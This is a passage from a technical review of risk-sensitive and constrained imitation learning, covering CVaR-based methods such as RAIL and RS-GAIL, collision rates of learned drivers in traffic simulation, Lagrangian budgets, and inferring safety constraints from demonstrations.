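RS-GAIL therefore compares sets of occupancy measures. Each of a policy's runs gets a weight between 0 and $1/q$, and the weights average 1. One choice gives the worst tenth of runs a weight of 10 and the rest 0, while another weights all runs equally. Each choice produces an occupancy measure, and the set of these measures describes the policy's risk, because the CVaR for any cost function is the highest average cost within the set. The method matches each reweighting of the learner's runs to the closest reweighting of the expert's, and trains the learner to reduce the largest remaining distance.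 In the two-lane example, one reweighting of the learner's runs consists entirely of near-lane driving, and no permitted reweighting of the expert's runs is close to it, so the learner has to change.

RAIL, by contrast, compares the learner's reweighted runs with the expert's plain average. It would generally penalize even an exact copy of the expert, because the copy's worst runs differ from its average ones. RAIL therefore pushes the learner to have fewer bad runs than the expert, while RS-GAIL allows it to be as risky as the expert. RS-GAIL imitates the expert more faithfully, which is a drawback when the expert's own worst runs are bad, as they were on Walker and Humanoid.

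One algorithm, JS-RS-GAIL, measures the distance between occupancy measures with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the other, W-RS-GAIL, uses the Wasserstein distance. Both try a few values for the weight on CVaR. When they update the discriminator, they give extra weight to the worst share of the expert's demonstrations and of the learner's runs.

To add risk to the tasks, Lacotte and colleagues added random noise to the actions on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a pendulum. On Hopper and Walker, they multiplied the cost by a random factor that varied more in situations the expert rarely visited. They used 100 demonstrations and defined the tail as the worst 30% of runs, much less extreme than the worst 10% used in RAIL. The testing was far more thorough than in 2017. Each figure below is an average over the last 100 policies from each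 of ten training seeds, with 300 runs per policy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| CVaR, worst 30% | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | JS-RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

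GAIL's tail is worse than the expert's on all four tasks, so the 2017 finding still holds, but more weakly, when the tasks are noisy. On Hopper, the shortfall is 12% of the expert's figure instead of half. RAIL improves on GAIL on three tasks, though only the Walker result is clearly outside the error ranges. On Pendulum, RAIL's average cost was 1,150, compared with 907 for GAIL, which contradicts the claim that average performance does not get worse.

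JS-RS-GAIL has the best CVaR in every row, but it is clearly ahead of RAIL only on CartPole. Lacotte and colleagues report a significant advantage when they average only the best ten of the last 100 policies. They used the results themselves to pick those ten, separately for each measure, so the figures overstate how well a developer's policies would perform. On Hopper, RAIL did slightly better on the combination of mean and CVaR that the algorithms were meant to minimise.

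The reason for the gains is also uncertain. On Hopper and Walker, the weight on CVaR was only 0.05, so a run in the worst 30% counted 17% more than a run outside that group. The risk-sensitive methods also took one policy step per round while GAIL took three, and their training began with 100 rounds of GAIL. Differences in tuning might explain some of the improvement on Walker.

The paper gives results for W-RS-GAIL only on CartPole, where W-RS-GAIL had a CVaR of −59, compared with −30 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL and −208 for JS-RS-GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues suspect that their small network, whose weights they clipped to keep it smooth, could not represent a good enough cost function.

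### Matching the whole distribution of returns

RAIL and RS-GAIL each measure risk at a single tail share, and both train policies that respond only to the current state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) criticises both choices. A human driver who has scraped a hazard may drive more cautiously for the rest of the run. If the state does not record the scrape, a policy without memory can only imitate the average of cautious and normal driving, and its distribution of returns will differ from the human's, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

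They propose matching the expert's whole distribution of returns in Wasserstein distance. To make this manageable, the policy keeps track of only one extra number, the reward collected so far, rounded to a grid. They prove that such a policy can reproduce the expert's return distribution, apart from the rounding error. Their first algorithm, RS-BC, is behavioural cloning with this number added to the state. Their second, RS-KT, uses the environment's known transition probabilities to search for the policy whose returns best fit those in the demonstrations. Both algorithms require the expert's reward to be known.

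If the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is at most $\epsilon$, their CVaRs over the worst fraction $q$ of runs differ by at most $\epsilon/q$. RS-KT needs about $(T/\epsilon)^2\log(1/\delta)$ demonstrations to keep the distance within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, whatever the number of states. For runs of 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, bringing the CVaR of the worst tenth within 10 points of the expert's requires $\epsilon=1$. That takes about 3 million demonstrations at 95% confidence, ignoring constants. A distance of 1 would still allow one run in 1,000 to lose all 1,000 points.

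Lazzati and Metelli prove that a stricter match, between return distributions in total variation, requires a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon in the worst case, even if the learner knows the environment and the reward. In a task with 20 states and five steps, about 130,000 demonstrations can still leave an expected total variation distance of at least 0.18.

They tested the idea on 50 small random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, using experts with memory. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns was 0.005 for RS-BC and 0.011 for RS-KT. It was 0.068 for both ordinary cloning and MIMIC-MD, barely better than with 300 demonstrations. When the expert had no memory, ordinary cloning did best. Memory therefore seems worthwhile for human demonstrations, but the experiments did not include an adversarial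 method or a realistic task.

### Applying CVaR to the constraint itself

All of these methods reduce the tail of a reward or of a learned cost. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) instead applies CVaR to a safety constraint specified by the designer. Its method is closer to cloning than to AIL. It trains a drone's policy to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the drone's position. A separate controller counteracts disturbances such as wind.

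The constraint keeps the drone on the safe side of straight boundaries. Let $\rho$ be the largest root-mean-square distance between the drone's actual and predicted positions. Requiring the CVaR of the overshoot to stay at or below zero, for every distribution of positions within that distance, then amounts to keeping a margin of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{q/n}}$$

from each of $n$ boundaries. With two boundaries and $\rho=1$ cm, the margin is 4.5 cm for the worst tenth of outcomes and 45 cm for the worst thousandth. The training loss includes a penalty whenever the predicted next position enters the margin.

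In the simulation, the expert flew a circle that just touched two boundaries, so even a small error could take a policy that copied it closely outside. Policies trained without the safety term entered the unsafe region, with or without disturbances. With the term, the drone cut the corner near the boundaries and followed the circle elsewhere. The paper shows this in plots and does not count violations. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose $\rho$ by trial and error, and the rest of the loss can outweigh a penalty, so the policy has no worst-case guarantee. Still, this approach avoids RAIL's main weakness because it treats crossing a boundary, rather than harmless dithering, as danger.

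It is still uncertain whether newer adversarial algorithms have a worse cost tail than the expert. The results described earlier for DAC and MB-AIL are average returns, which don't show how good or bad the tail is. A convincing comparison would require several separately trained policies per algorithm, because the results for GAIL varied so much. It would also require many more than 50 runs from each, because getting 50 runs in the worst 1% takes 5,000 runs.

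## Collisions and other violations in driving

Researchers can measure how closely a learned driver resembles a human by how far it strays from the path a human took in the same traffic, and how safe it is by how often it collides or leaves the road. A driver can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a car can stay within a metre of the recorded path and still clip a lorry, or fall ten metres behind the human's recorded position and harm nobody.

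Counting violations requires a *closed-loop* test, in which the learner's actions move the car and so determine what it encounters next. The review *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that most generative planners still rely on open-loop tests, which only compare a planned path with the recorded one. Such tests can't reveal compounding error, because the car never reaches the positions its mistakes would lead to.

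### One learned driver among recorded cars

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL on the NGSIM data, which are public recordings of traffic on two Californian highways. Each recording covers 45 minutes on a stretch of 500 to 640 metres. In each simulated run, the learner controls one car for ten seconds, or 100 steps. It receives 51 numbers, mostly the distance and relative speed of whatever lies along 20 beams around the car, and chooses an acceleration and a turn rate. The other cars repeat their recorded movements, except that a car about to hit the learner's car from behind can brake.

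A run ends early if the learner collides, leaves the road or reverses. Because GAIL's reward is always positive, the learner loses the reward it would have received in the remaining steps. A learner that matches the humans receives 0.69 per step, so it loses about 62 before discounting if it crashes after one second, but almost nothing if it crashes at the last step. Some of the learner's caution may therefore come from the rule for ending runs rather than from the human demonstrations, as with the Hopper robot that learned to stay upright without demonstrations.

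Kuefler and colleagues tested each policy 20 times on each of 1,000 scenes. For about the first two seconds, a cloned policy stayed closer to the recorded position than GAIL did. After that, the cloned policy's error built up and GAIL was more accurate.

They also measured the share of runs with a collision, the time spent more than a metre off the road, and how often the car braked harder than 3 m/s². A GAIL policy with memory came closest to the human data on collisions and time off the road, and did considerably better than the clones on both. It braked hard less often than humans do, which may not be a good sign, because hard braking sometimes prevents a crash. The paper plots these rates but doesn't tabulate them, so its results are better for ranking the methods than for estimating how often each one crashes.

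### Several learned drivers at once

A policy trained with GAIL to drive among recorded human drivers works poorly when it controls many cars, because the neighbouring cars are now driven by copies of the policy that share its small errors. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* that this brings back covariate shift, which GAIL was supposed to remove by having the policy practise in the environment. One car's mistake disrupts the cars around it, and the failures spread.

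Their remedy, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), trains one policy to drive many cars together. Training adds ten cars every 200 rounds until there are 100. In 10,000 test runs with 100 controlled cars, PS-GAIL stayed closer to the human paths over 20 seconds than single-car GAIL did, and had lower rates of collisions, hard braking and off-road driving. These rates are shares of all recorded instances, not runs, so they are not comparable with the 2017 rates.

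*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives numbers from a later comparison. Each model drove 20 cars for five seconds in 15 scenes from NGSIM, where traffic is often congested, and 15 from HighD, which records freer-flowing traffic on German highways. The rule-based drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front.

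| Driver | Position error, NGSIM | Collisions, NGSIM | Position error, HighD | Collisions, HighD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10.4 m | 53 | 13.6 m | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 113 | 2.4 m | 0 |
| Rule-based, standard settings | 27.8 m | 0 | 18.3 m | 0 |
| Rule-based, fitted to each driver | 5.9 m | 0 | 8.0 m | 0 |

On NGSIM, a car that never changes speed resembles the humans more closely than GAIL does but has twice as many collisions. The rule-based driver with standard settings resembles them least and has none. Position error is evidently a poor guide to safety. (A count of 53 among 20 cars probably includes the same crash at several time steps, so it isn't a number of separate accidents.)

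The fitted rule-based driver shows that realism and safety can go together. However, its clean record depends on its formula's assumption that only the car in front matters. In a separate merging test, the plain version collided often because it did not account for cars joining from the side. A version that accounted for merging and was fitted to human drivers had no collisions, and 21 people who watched videos of it and of real traffic told them apart only 56% of the time.

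### A penalty for collisions

In Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, the learner gets an explicit penalty for bad driving on top of the discriminator's signal. The method's name is reward augmented imitation learning. Its abbreviation is also RAIL, but it has nothing to do with the risk-averse method of Santara and colleagues, which penalises the worst runs by the discriminator's own measure. Here the designer decides what counts as bad:

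$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}R & \text{in a collision}\\ R & \text{at least 10 cm off the road}\\ R/2 & \text{braking at 3 m/s}^2\text{ or harder}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If several penalties apply, only the largest counts. A smooth version of the penalty starts earlier, when the car is half a metre inside the road's edge or braking at 2 m/s², and grows gradually from there. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this early warning makes it easier to learn which actions lead to trouble.

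In tests with 100 controlled cars on held-out recordings, both versions reduced collisions, off-road driving and hard braking compared with PS-GAIL. The cars also followed the human drivers' paths more closely, and their lane changes and the gaps between them were more like those of human drivers. The paper shows the size of these effects only in charts. Each result comes from the best of three trained policies, with a penalty size chosen by searching between 0 and 5,000, so a developer who trains once may see less improvement.

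The penalty lowers the violation rate without setting a limit on it. The 2019 derivation starts from a strict constraint, under which forbidden actions have probability zero, but the algorithm replaces the constraint with a price. Let $m(\pi)$ be the mismatch with the humans and $v(\pi)$ the expected number of violating steps per run. Training then tries to minimise

$$m(\pi)+R\,v(\pi).$$

Risking a violation remains worthwhile whenever it improves the match by more than the expected penalty. Suppose squeezing into a tight gap, as humans do, improves the match by 2 and causes one step of collision with probability $x$. With a penalty of $R=2{,}000$, squeezing in is worthwhile whenever $x$ is below one in 1,000. Removing the incentive when $x$ is one in a million would take a penalty of 2 million.

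In theory, if some violation-free policy has a mismatch of $m_0$, the policy that minimises the sum of mismatch and penalties has at most $m_0/R$ violating steps, where $R$ is the penalty per violating step. But $m_0$ is unknown, and training a neural network by gradient steps doesn't guarantee reaching the minimum.

A penalty also provides no information about a type of collision that never occurs in training. The method builds on PS-GAIL, which trains on about 18 million steps, or 500 hours of driving. A type of crash that happens on average once in 1,000 hours has a 61% chance of never appearing in that time. A safety layer instead blocks actions judged unsafe before the car takes them. Researchers have also tested this approach on highway data.

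The penalty's effect on realism depends on how often the human drivers did what it penalises. The recorded drivers hardly ever collide or leave the road, so penalising those events mostly rules out behaviour that was unrealistic anyway, which may be why realism improved in 2019. But humans do sometimes brake hard, and a large enough penalty would stop the learner from doing so even when it should. A hard stop lasting one second incurs a penalty of $5R$, the same as five steps of contact, so this formula can penalise a brief sideswipe less than an emergency stop. The designer has to find the right weight by trial and error, whereas methods that set a fixed limit on violations adjust the weight during training to meet that limit.

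### Waymo's test on difficult scenes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tried a similar combination at a much larger scale. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Most segments are uneventful, so the researchers sorted them by difficulty. They trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labeled segments to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash if it drove the segment in simulation. They then used the classifier's scores to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate set of 4 million segments.

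The study compared behavioural cloning, MGAIL, reinforcement learning alone, and BC-SAC. MGAIL is a version of GAIL that uses the simulator's known vehicle dynamics. The reinforcement learning applies a penalty that starts a metre from another vehicle or the road's edge and grows as the car gets closer. BC-SAC adds a cloning term to that reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of segments with at least one collision or departure from the road, for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the data. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver.

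| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Adversarial imitation (MGAIL) fails less often than behavior cloning on every set of scenes. BC-SAC fails 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest scenes and about a fifth less often on the next two sets, but 15% more often on all segments. That last difference is about the size of the variation between training runs. It is clearer for policies trained on all the data, which have failure rates of 3.35% for BC-SAC and 2.48% for MGAIL.

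The overall effect of the change therefore depends on how common hard scenes are. In 10,000 ordinary segments, about 100 would belong to the hardest 1%, and BC-SAC would avoid fewer than two failures in those. Taken at face value, the last column implies that it would have 36 more failures across all 10,000.

None of these drivers is close to safe enough for the road. A driver that fails in 2.45% of ten-second segments fails about once every seven minutes.

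Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each method by type. MGAIL clipped an object at the side 16 times, compared with eight for BC-SAC, and left the road eight times, compared with two. They suspect that MGAIL is insensitive to small collisions in otherwise realistic driving because it has no explicit penalty for contact. That fits the earlier calculation that matching objectives penalize rare contact very little. BC-SAC had seven collisions from straying into another lane and MGAIL had none, possibly because BC-SAC was not rewarded for obeying traffic rules.

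BC-SAC worked best when its weights balanced imitation and reward. A small extra reward for progress got the car noticeably further with little loss of safety, but a large one increased failures.

### Results since 2025

Adversarial imitation is still used to simulate traffic, and recent work has identified two ways the discriminator can produce bad drivers. The first is that AIRL's mostly negative reward creates an incentive to crash early. An earlier fix added a constant 5 to the reward. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) points out that a constant is unreliable, because a better discriminator gives lower rewards and so leaves less reason to avoid a crash. The paper instead adjusts the added amount in every round to keep the average reward at a chosen level. This removes the incentive to crash early, but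 it also means that the designer sets how strongly the driver is motivated to stay on the road.

The second problem arises in dense traffic. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that drives well while two of its neighbours collide. Such collisions are very rare in human data, so the discriminator gives the well-driven car a low score. The signal becomes noisier as the discriminator takes more neighbours into account. DecompGAIL therefore scores how a car fits the road separately from how it behaves towards each neighbour, and leaves out interactions between the neighbours.

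DecompGAIL narrowly had the best overall score on Waymo's 2025 benchmark for simulated traffic, at 0.7864 to 0.7858. In a separate validation test, adversarial training raised the cloned starting policy's score for realistic collision behaviour from 0.967 to 0.984. Without the part that compares a car with its neighbours, adversarial training instead lowered the score from 0.967 to 0.957.

These scores measure realism, meaning how probable the recorded outcome is among the model's simulated ones. Safe driving usually scores well because most recordings contain no crash. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes an exception in which sensor noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. A policy improved by reinforcement learning avoided the edge in every simulated run and scored much lower than the less safe policy it started from.

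Combining imitation with reinforcement learning continues to reduce collisions. *Apollo World* (2026) fine-tuned simulated drivers first on recordings and then with rewards. The second stage cut their collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%. Their average distance from the recorded path over four seconds rose from 74 to 78 cm, so they would look slightly worse if judged by position alone.

Collision rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) reports the share of cars involved in at least one collision, 7.3% for one of the methods it lists, whereas Lu and colleagues count segments and include departures from the road. The test scenes also differ. *RAD* (2025) trains a driving policy by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tests it on 337 reconstructed scenes chosen for their high risk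 of collision. Zero collisions in those scenes would still leave a 95% upper limit of about 0.9% on the collision rate, and only for scenes of that kind.

### Collisions that the simulator causes

Some of these collisions may not be the learner's fault. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the learner does, so if the learner drives a little slower than the original human driver, the car behind may hit it. Kuefler and colleagues warned that this made their collision counts artificially high, even with emergency braking. Their rule-based driver, which should never collide, collided about as often as GAIL with memory.

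That comparison suggests that much of GAIL's collision rate in 2017 came from the simulator. In the 2021 comparison, however, the rule-based drivers had no collisions in the same scenes where GAIL had 53, so the simulator can't have made those collisions unavoidable.

Waymo's results allow a rough correction for replayed cars running into the learner, which accounted for 15 of the 40 sorted failures for BC-SAC and 6 of the 40 for MGAIL. BC-SAC is probably in the way more often because it covers less distance than the human did. Leaving these cases out would lower the failure rate on the hardest scenes from 2.59% to about 1.6% for BC-SAC, and from 4.21% to about 3.6% for MGAIL. If the same proportions held for all segments, BC-SAC would also have a slightly lower failure rate there, at about 1.8% compared with 2.1% for MGAIL. But the sorted failures all came from difficult scenes, and 40 per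 method is a small sample.

Not every such crash is an artefact of replay. In one of Waymo's examples, the driver trained only by reinforcement learning slowed down in an intersection and the car behind hit it. A real driver in the car behind might or might not have braked in time. Replay can also hide mistakes. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original human merge, the replayed car slows down in the same way even if the learner merges badly.

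The obvious remedy is to simulate other cars that react. *CausalDrive* (2026) reports that driving planners have far fewer of these "ghost" collisions in its reactive simulator than in replayed traffic. *Apollo World* measures a "repair rate", the share of collisions in replay that disappear once the other cars can react. Neither figure measures whether the reactions are realistic. Cars that always gave way would remove even more collisions, including some that the learner would cause on a real road.

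Collisions are common even without replayed traffic. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) tested TF++, an existing driving model trained by imitation, in CARLA, a simulator that controls the other cars itself. On the validation routes, TF++ had 1.63 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre but rarely ran a red light or a stop sign. Recorded cars that fail to react can't explain this collision rate, but the routes contain many staged hazards, so it is weak evidence of how often TF++ would collide in ordinary driving.

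## Adding constraints to training, or inferring them from demonstrations

A hand-set collision penalty puts a fixed price on each violation. Constrained imitation starts from a limit instead. The learner should match the expert as closely as it can while its expected cost stays within a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; m(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le b.$$

Here $m(\pi)$ is the mismatch with the expert, such as GAIL's divergence, and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run. This approach assumes that someone can specify the cost, for example with a contact sensor. When nobody can, other methods try to infer the constraint from what the expert avoids.

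### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The usual approach turns the limit back into a penalty but lets its weight change during training. The weight $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; m(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big).$$

After each round of practice, the algorithm estimates the learner's average cost and updates the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-b)\},$$

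where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the learner is over budget and falls while it is under. With a budget of 50 unsafe steps per run, an average of 60 and $\eta=0.01$, it rises by 0.1 per round.

Suppose that crossing a hazard improves the robot's match by 1 and causes one unsafe step, and that the budget is 0.1 unsafe steps per run. The best policy within the budget crosses in a tenth of its runs, but no fixed weight makes it the only optimal policy. The robot does best by always crossing if the weight is below 1 and by never crossing if it is above 1, while all crossing rates are equally good at exactly 1. The weight therefore moves back and forth around 1, rising by $0.9\eta$ after a round of always crossing and falling by $0.1\eta$ after a round of never crossing. Over time, there are nine rounds without crossings for each round with them. The average over all rounds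 meets the budget exactly, but the policy from the last round may cross every time.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, define the algorithm's output as a policy drawn at random from those of all rounds, which is the policy the average describes. In their experiments, they also made the weight respond to the current excess and its rate of change, which dampens the swings.

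A policy that meets its budget can still do a lot of harm in single runs. An average of 50 unsafe steps per run allows 500 in one run out of ten. Setting the budget to zero may not prevent rare violations. A run can't have fewer than zero unsafe steps, so the penalty weight can then never fall, and it rises only in rounds with a violation. If a round consists of two runs and one run in 1,000 has a violation, the weight stays the same in about 499 rounds out of 500. Whatever value the weight has reached, a sufficiently rare violation can still be worth the penalty, as it can with a weight set by hand.

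### Imitating within the expert's average cost

Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, added a budget to GAIL. Their learner can measure the cost of each step but doesn't know the limit, so it uses the average cost of the demonstrations as its budget. They compared three ways of enforcing it:

- CCIL uses the multiplier described above.
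- MALM also holds back 30% of each batch of practice data and uses it to tune the multiplier, so that imitation and cost stay in balance.
- CVAG has no multiplier. If the learner's average cost is within the budget, the policy step improves the imitation, and otherwise it only reduces the cost.

The tests covered 12 simulated tasks, with ten demonstrations and five training seeds for each. Six tasks have a robot moving among hazards, and the other six are MuJoCo tasks with limits on speed or on the force of actions. Every unsafe step counts as one violation. Each cell in the table gives the learner's return as a percentage of the expert's, followed by the number of unsafe steps per run beyond the expert's average.

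| Task | Expert's unsafe steps | GAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 51 | 95 / 7 | 94 / 10 | 95 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Car robot, pressing buttons | 197 | 61 / 18 | 58 / 1 | 52 / 13 | 42 / 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 548 | 95 / 392 | 44 / 0 | 81 / 0 | 53 / 0 |
| Ant | 653 | 96 / 242 | 80 / 11 | 86 / 0 | 78 / 5 |
| Walker | 130 | 99 / 10 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 2 | 97 / 0 |

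GAIL exceeded the expert's average cost on all 12 tasks. CVAG stayed within it on seven, MALM on six and CCIL on five. Behavioural cloning, which ignores cost, also did so on five. Shao and colleagues consider MALM the best compromise, because staying within the budget often reduced task performance. For example, CVAG stayed within the budget on a button-pressing task for a four-legged robot but earned only 6% of the expert's return.

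LGAIL, an earlier method in the comparison, had a stricter cost limit, 90% of the lowest cost among the demonstrations. Its final cost still exceeded the expert's average on eight tasks, so including a limit in the objective evidently doesn't ensure that training meets it.

The budgets are also generous. In the first task in the table, which is similar to the floor robot's, the expert spends an average of 51 steps per run in contact with something it should avoid, and a learner with a perfect score in this comparison is as unsafe as that expert.

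### Using the demonstrations themselves as the constraint

*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) presents SCOPIL, a method that uses imitation as the constraint instead of the objective. It maximises the task's reward while requiring the policy to stay close to the demonstrations. The learner receives the reward but no information about costs. A multiplier raises the weight on imitation whenever the policy gives the demonstrated actions too little probability.

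The method measures closeness with the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that behavioural cloning minimises, because the divergence in the opposite direction would require the expert's probabilities. It also rewards entropy in both the task objective and the constraint, so that the constraint doesn't force the policy to copy the demonstrations rigidly.

The test was a marble maze in which the learner tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without letting it drop below a line or enter a circle. After training on 40 demonstrated games, SCOPIL averaged 0.087 violations per game. Training on the reward alone averaged 1.99, and an earlier method that learns a cost function with a classifier averaged 1.54, even with eight times as much practice. The demonstrators had passed the circle on both sides, and Papadopoulos and Vouros report that the classifier-based method steered the ball between the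 two routes, much like the learner that drove into the tree.

SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71 violations per game with seven circles and two lines. All the test games started from the same ball positions as the demonstrations, so neither figure measures how the policy behaves from a new position. Papadopoulos and Vouros leave hard constraints to future work.

### What an expert's avoidance reveals

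Suppose a human drives the robot towards a goal straight ahead and steers around a patch of floor on the way. If the reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, crossing the patch would have scored higher, so the human must have had another reason to avoid it. The human also never visits the far corner of the room, but this doesn't show whether the corner is dangerous, because going there would have wasted time either way.

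In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the rule for an optimal expert and a finite set of states. An action the expert never takes needs extra cost if and only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's own choice. The rule works only if the reward is known, because otherwise the human may have avoided the patch simply because it was unpleasant to drive on.

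*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm generates runs that obey all the known limits, such as the robot's dynamics, and score better than the demonstration. Each of these runs must break the unknown constraint. The algorithm then searches for a set of unsafe states that every generated run enters and no demonstration does.

Kim and colleagues replaced the search with a game that resembles AIL and works with neural networks. Each round has two steps.

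1. A policy learns to maximise the known reward, while its cost under the current candidate constraint stays no higher than the expert's.
2. The algorithm picks a new candidate constraint, the one that assigns the most extra cost to all the policies so far compared with the expert.

They prove that at least one round produces a constraint whose policy earns at least the expert's return and has a true expected cost at most $\bar\epsilon T$ above the expert's. Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error per step in choosing constraints, which shrinks over the rounds. With $\bar\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$ steps, the bound still allows one unsafe step per run beyond the expert's cost. The proof requires the true constraint to be among the candidates and does not account for error from limited demonstrations.

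In this game, a policy trained with an entropy bonus occasionally visits every reachable state, including the far corner. The easiest way to distinguish it from the expert is to forbid every state the expert did not visit. This constraint does no harm on the original task, but a robot that keeps it for a new task can't reach a goal in the corner.

### Several tasks, one constraint

Demonstrations of other tasks show which of the unvisited places are allowed. If a second human drives to the corner to fetch something, the corner can't be forbidden. Kim and colleagues therefore play the game on several tasks at once. Each task has its own known reward, policy and multiplier, but a single constraint has to account for all the tasks.

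They tested this with a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The robot could walk through the walls, at a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. A constraint learned from one task included imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging the ten, or taking their highest value at each point, also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

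Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be optimal for its own task and use up the whole constraint budget, and none may be a mixture of the others. A problem with 20 states and two actions would therefore need 40 tasks, and the coarse grid of the robot's floor would need millions.

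They consider this more than a robot needs and offer a weaker guarantee for new tasks that come from the same source as the old ones. Ignoring constants, it takes about

$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\frac{2T}{\epsilon}\Big)^2$$

tasks to estimate, for each of $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidate constraints, the learner's average excess cost to within $\epsilon$. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 steps, $\epsilon=10$ and 95% confidence, that is about 400,000 tasks. The maze shows that ten can be enough in a favourable case. But the guarantee is an average over tasks, so the robot may still be unsafe on an unusual one.

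### A safe set built from safe demonstrations

People's reward functions are rarely known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, an algorithm that infers constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It requires only that the demonstrators all respect the same constraints, whatever their goals.

It describes each demonstrator by a few average totals, called features, and assumes that every constraint's cost is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the features are steps spent close to hazards and steps spent speeding. Demonstrator A averages 10 and 0, and demonstrator B averages 0 and 20. Choosing between their policies by coin toss averages 5 and 10, and the resulting cost is halfway between theirs. If both demonstrators are within the limit, so is the mixture. The safe set therefore contains every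 policy whose features match some mixture of the demonstrators', and for a new task the robot searches that set for the best policy.

The set is cautious. It excludes a policy that averages 5 and 5, even though that policy speeds less than the mixture and gets close to hazards no more often. The data don't prove that less speeding is always safer, since an unknown constraint might require a minimum speed. Adding a third demonstrator who neither speeds nor gets close to hazards would bring the policy into the set, because a mixture of half A, a quarter B and a quarter the third demonstrator averages exactly 5 and 5. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

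This guarantee is proven, but it covers only expected discounted cost, so single runs can still go far over the limit. The guarantee is much stronger if the demonstrators' cost is exactly zero. Every policy in the set then also has zero expected cost, and because costs are never negative, it violates the constraint with probability zero.

Nobody knows the features exactly, however, and estimating them from recordings weakens the result. To keep the excess over every limit below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the proof requires more than

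$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

runs from each of $k$ demonstrators, with $d$ features and $n$ constraints. For 200 demonstrators, ten features, three constraints, $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 470,000 runs each. A hazard that the features don't describe is outside the proof altogether.

In the experiments, CoCoRL's policies stayed safe on small grids and at a simulated road junction, where CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, so the car defaulted to waiting in front of the junction, which is safe but gives no reward. Policies from versions of inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

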